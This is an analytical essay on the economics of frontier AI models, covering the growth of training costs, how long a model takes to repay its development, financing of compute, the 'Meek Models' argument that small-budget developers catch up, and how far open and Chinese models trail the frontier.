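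Dividing a research budget among models is partly arbitrary, since an experiment that fails this year may save a training run next year. But most of the money goes into finding a training recipe, which a competitor would need to know before it could copy only the final run.

### How fast training costs have grown

In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford.

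Epoch AI now estimates faster growth. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The two rates are consistent, because five times the compute costs 3.4 times as much on chips that deliver 1.49 times as much compute per dollar. At 3.5-fold annual growth, the cost of a $140 million training run would rise to $490 million after one year and $1.7 billion after two.

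Such projections look less secure after a December 4, 2026 post on X by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that people overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to the post, as Nesov quotes it, "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often considerably fewer. backslashN reports a follow-up in which McCandlish said that the count includes reinforcement learning. At the H100 rental price, each of these models cost less than $140 million to train.

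McCandlish's statement about most Claude models is compatible with Epoch AI's trend, which follows only the five largest models at any time. Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus fall below 10²⁶ and that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed it, with Fable 5 at perhaps 3 × 10²⁶. At the same price, Fable 5 would still cost only about $420 million. The count may also omit the compute that larger models used to write some of the training text.

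McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic, as a newly listed company, has an interest in appearing efficient, but McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for regulating models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Anthropic expects to affect it more than most competitors.

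In the post that gives Anthropic's loss curve, as summarized in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan says a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Spending figures support this. Anthropic's total compute bill has grown about fourfold a year even though most of its recent models each took a modest run, so the cost of a single run is becoming a poor guide to how much a developer must spend to compete.

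### Repaying a model before it is overtaken

A model repays its development cost F if

monthly revenue × gross margin × months of sales > F

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for inference. Anthropic's was 40% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The table shows the monthly revenue that would repay the $1.8 billion from the example.

| Months before customers leave | Revenue needed at a 40% margin | Revenue needed at a 60% margin |
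|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 6 | $750 million | $500 million |
| 12 | $375 million | $250 million |

In 2026, three Anthropic models were each the company's best released model for only a few weeks or months. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, according to 机器之心.

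A model can keep selling after it is overtaken, though. In July 2026, Opus 4.6 still accounted for 6.9% of what companies that use Ramp spent on Anthropic's models, although Anthropic had since released Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (Willison, 2026). Developers can also spread the cost of one pretrained model over several versions built on it. Nesov suspects, for example, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training.

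A more serious problem for the developer is that some of a new model's sales replace sales of its old one. If 60% of the revenue would have come in anyway, only 40% counts toward recovering the new model's cost, and every figure in the table must be 2.5 times as high. The Ramp data suggest that being the best model is not enough to attract most of the spending. Fable 5 took 8% of spending in its first full month, compared with 28% for the cheaper Opus 4.8. Willison thinks Fable's price made it less popular. Because Fable costs more per token, its share of use was even smaller than its share of spending. One month of data from one expense company can't show how many new customers Fable brought in, and some of Opus 4.8's customers may have come to Anthropic because of its strongest model.

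A developer can also lose money every year even if every model earns back its cost. Suppose each model costs 3.5 times as much as the one before and earns twice its cost in the following year. A $1 billion model earns $2 billion while the company spends $3.5 billion on the next, a loss of $1.5 billion. A year later, the second model earns $7 billion while the company spends $12.25 billion on the third, and the loss grows to $5.25 billion. The company makes a profit only if its spending less than doubles in a year. If the last model earns less than expected, the company has too little revenue to cover its largest bill.

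Anthropic was in this position in 2025. Its revenue exceeded its inference costs by $1.8 billion, which covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on research and development compute. Since then its revenue has grown faster than its costs. Compute came to 151% of revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it came to 58% in the third quarter of 2026, up from the quarter before. With a compute bill of nearly $10 billion, that share implies quarterly revenue of about $17 billion.

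Revenue at both leading American developers has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. In the quarter when Anthropic's revenue first passed OpenAI's, Anthropic reported its first profit, while OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI also pays to serve hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free.

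### Who can finance the next system

Developers have to order chips and data centers long before they know what the next model will earn. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, several times as long as a model stays at the frontier. Anthropic's prospectus lists about $800 billion of chip contracts, according to Downing. That is nearly 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company can meet the contracts comfortably only if it keeps growing.

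Investors have been willing to bet on that growth. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November 2026 share offering, the largest on record, the Associated Press reported. If Anthropic's compute spending continued to grow fourfold a year, the proceeds alone would pay for just under a year of it. But $81 billion is less than 5% of the company's valuation after the first day of trading, roughly $1.75 trillion, so Anthropic could raise a similar sum again while the share price holds. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

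The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck, not compute. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Together, these figures imply an investment of around $7 trillion. The two views partly concern different borrowers and periods, since a well-known developer can raise money for next year's chips more easily than a smaller cloud company can finance a decade of construction.

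Even the richest companies are close to spending all the cash their businesses produce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

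Chip supply also limits the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, about half as fast as training compute for frontier models. If a training run used 1% of the world's capacity today and both rates continued, a run seven years from now would need all of it. Training compute must therefore grow more slowly, or chip production must speed up. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, so developers have more room to serve customers.

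These sums favor a few companies, but the chips are less concentrated than the frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the five best-resourced frontier developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind and places Anthropic well behind OpenAI at that time. Anthropic nevertheless overtook OpenAI in revenue within months.

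### The argument that small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will close the gap between frontier developers and those with small budgets, even if a frontier model costs billions to develop and the cost grows every year. The paper compares a frontier developer, whose budget grows every year, with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Both start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ operations.

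The loss follows a Chinchilla-style law, L = 1.7 + 1,070/C^0.155. Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. These gains go to both developers. The frontier developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. The difference between their losses after t years is

gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^−α − A × (14^t × C₀)^−α

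where A is 1,070, C₀ is the starting compute, α is 0.155, 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and 14 is 3.92 × 3.57. The table applies this formula.

| Years | Frontier budget | Meek developer's reducible loss | Frontier developer's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
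| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years. From then on, the frontier developer has so little reducible loss left that more spending hardly helps, while the meek developer still gains from better chips and methods. With the much lower exponent of the 2020 scaling law, the gap would widen for nine or ten years before shrinking.

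People who only want to use a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed price per token pays for a model nine times larger each year, until the user can afford the frontier model itself. They find some support in public data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens drew closer to the best models. But when they use parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the gap between small and large models seems constant or growing.

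The argument depends heavily on the assumption that better algorithms help both developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach and several of the same researchers published later in 2025, found that most of the gain appears only at large scale. If better algorithms multiplied the meek developer's effective compute by 1.5 a year instead of 2.8, the gap after ten years would be 0.26 instead of 0.09. Companies also keep their best methods secret, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

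The formula also describes only how well a model predicts a fixed kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things that are not in human text. Those methods have produced much of the recent progress.

A small gap in loss can still mean a large gap in usefulness, as it did between Gopher and Chinchilla. After ten years in the table, the meek model has about seven times the reducible loss of the frontier model. If mistakes are proportional to reducible loss, and the meek model makes a mistake on 5% of steps, then the frontier model makes one on 0.7%. On single questions they score 95% and 99.3%, a difference few users would notice. On a task with 100 steps, the meek model succeeds 0.6% of the time and the frontier model about half the time.

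The three researchers and two colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion in a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In their example, one software engineer gives an agent a few hours of work at a time and checks it. The agent's success rate can only approach 100%, so cheap models eventually do nearly as well as larger ones. A second engineer wants the agent to do the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate, and keeps gaining from larger models. They therefore expect AI to spread widely for some kinds of work and stay concentrated for others.

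### How far behind open and Chinese models are

The clearest evidence on catching up comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese. When DeepSeek released V4 in spring 2026, the company said the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which open models often matched proprietary ones in less than a year.

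A short lag is good evidence that followers can keep up, but it does not confirm the Meek Models argument, which implies that the lag grows. In the formula, the meek developer needs 1.93 times as long as the frontier developer to reach any given loss, so it reaches the frontier's year-5 loss in year 9.7 and the frontier's year-10 loss in year 19.3. The gap in loss still shrinks, because the frontier developer's progress slows. If open models have stayed within a year of the frontier, their developers must also have had growing budgets, learned from the leaders' models or found better methods.

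In any case, DeepSeek is not a meek developer. Magic's comparison implies that training V4 Pro took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $11 million at the H100 rental price. That operation count is roughly a twelfth of 10²⁶, whereas the two budgets in the Meek Models example differ by a factor of 336,000 after ten years.

Magic's training runs are a better test of what a small budget can achieve. Its $0.5 million run matched V4 Pro's base model, the version before later training, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Its $4 million run beat every public open base model on held-out text. The compute saving over V4 Pro ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. A good recipe can therefore make up for a much smaller training budget. But Magic's recipe is private, the $0.5 million excludes the years of research behind it, and the comparison measured loss rather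 than the quality of finished work.

The leaders are also further ahead than their released models suggest. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index advances by 14 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, the internal model is about six months ahead of anything Anthropic sells, and a follower three to six months behind the released models is nine to twelve months behind the leader's best internal model.

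Released models matter more to customers, and followers already limit what the leaders can charge. The Next Web reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after corporate customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones. Because of such price cuts, a frontier model takes longer to recover its cost, even if no follower ever takes the lead.

Staying close to the frontier costs much less than leading it, but neither has been profitable. In 2025 MiniMax spent about $190 million a year on research and development compute and Z.ai about $370 million, compared with Anthropic's $4.1 billion. Many large companies could afford the smaller sums. But MiniMax's expenses were six times its revenue and Z.ai's nearly twelve times, while Anthropic's were about twice. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic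 combined. For now, they therefore depend on outside investors or profits from other businesses to stay close to the frontier.
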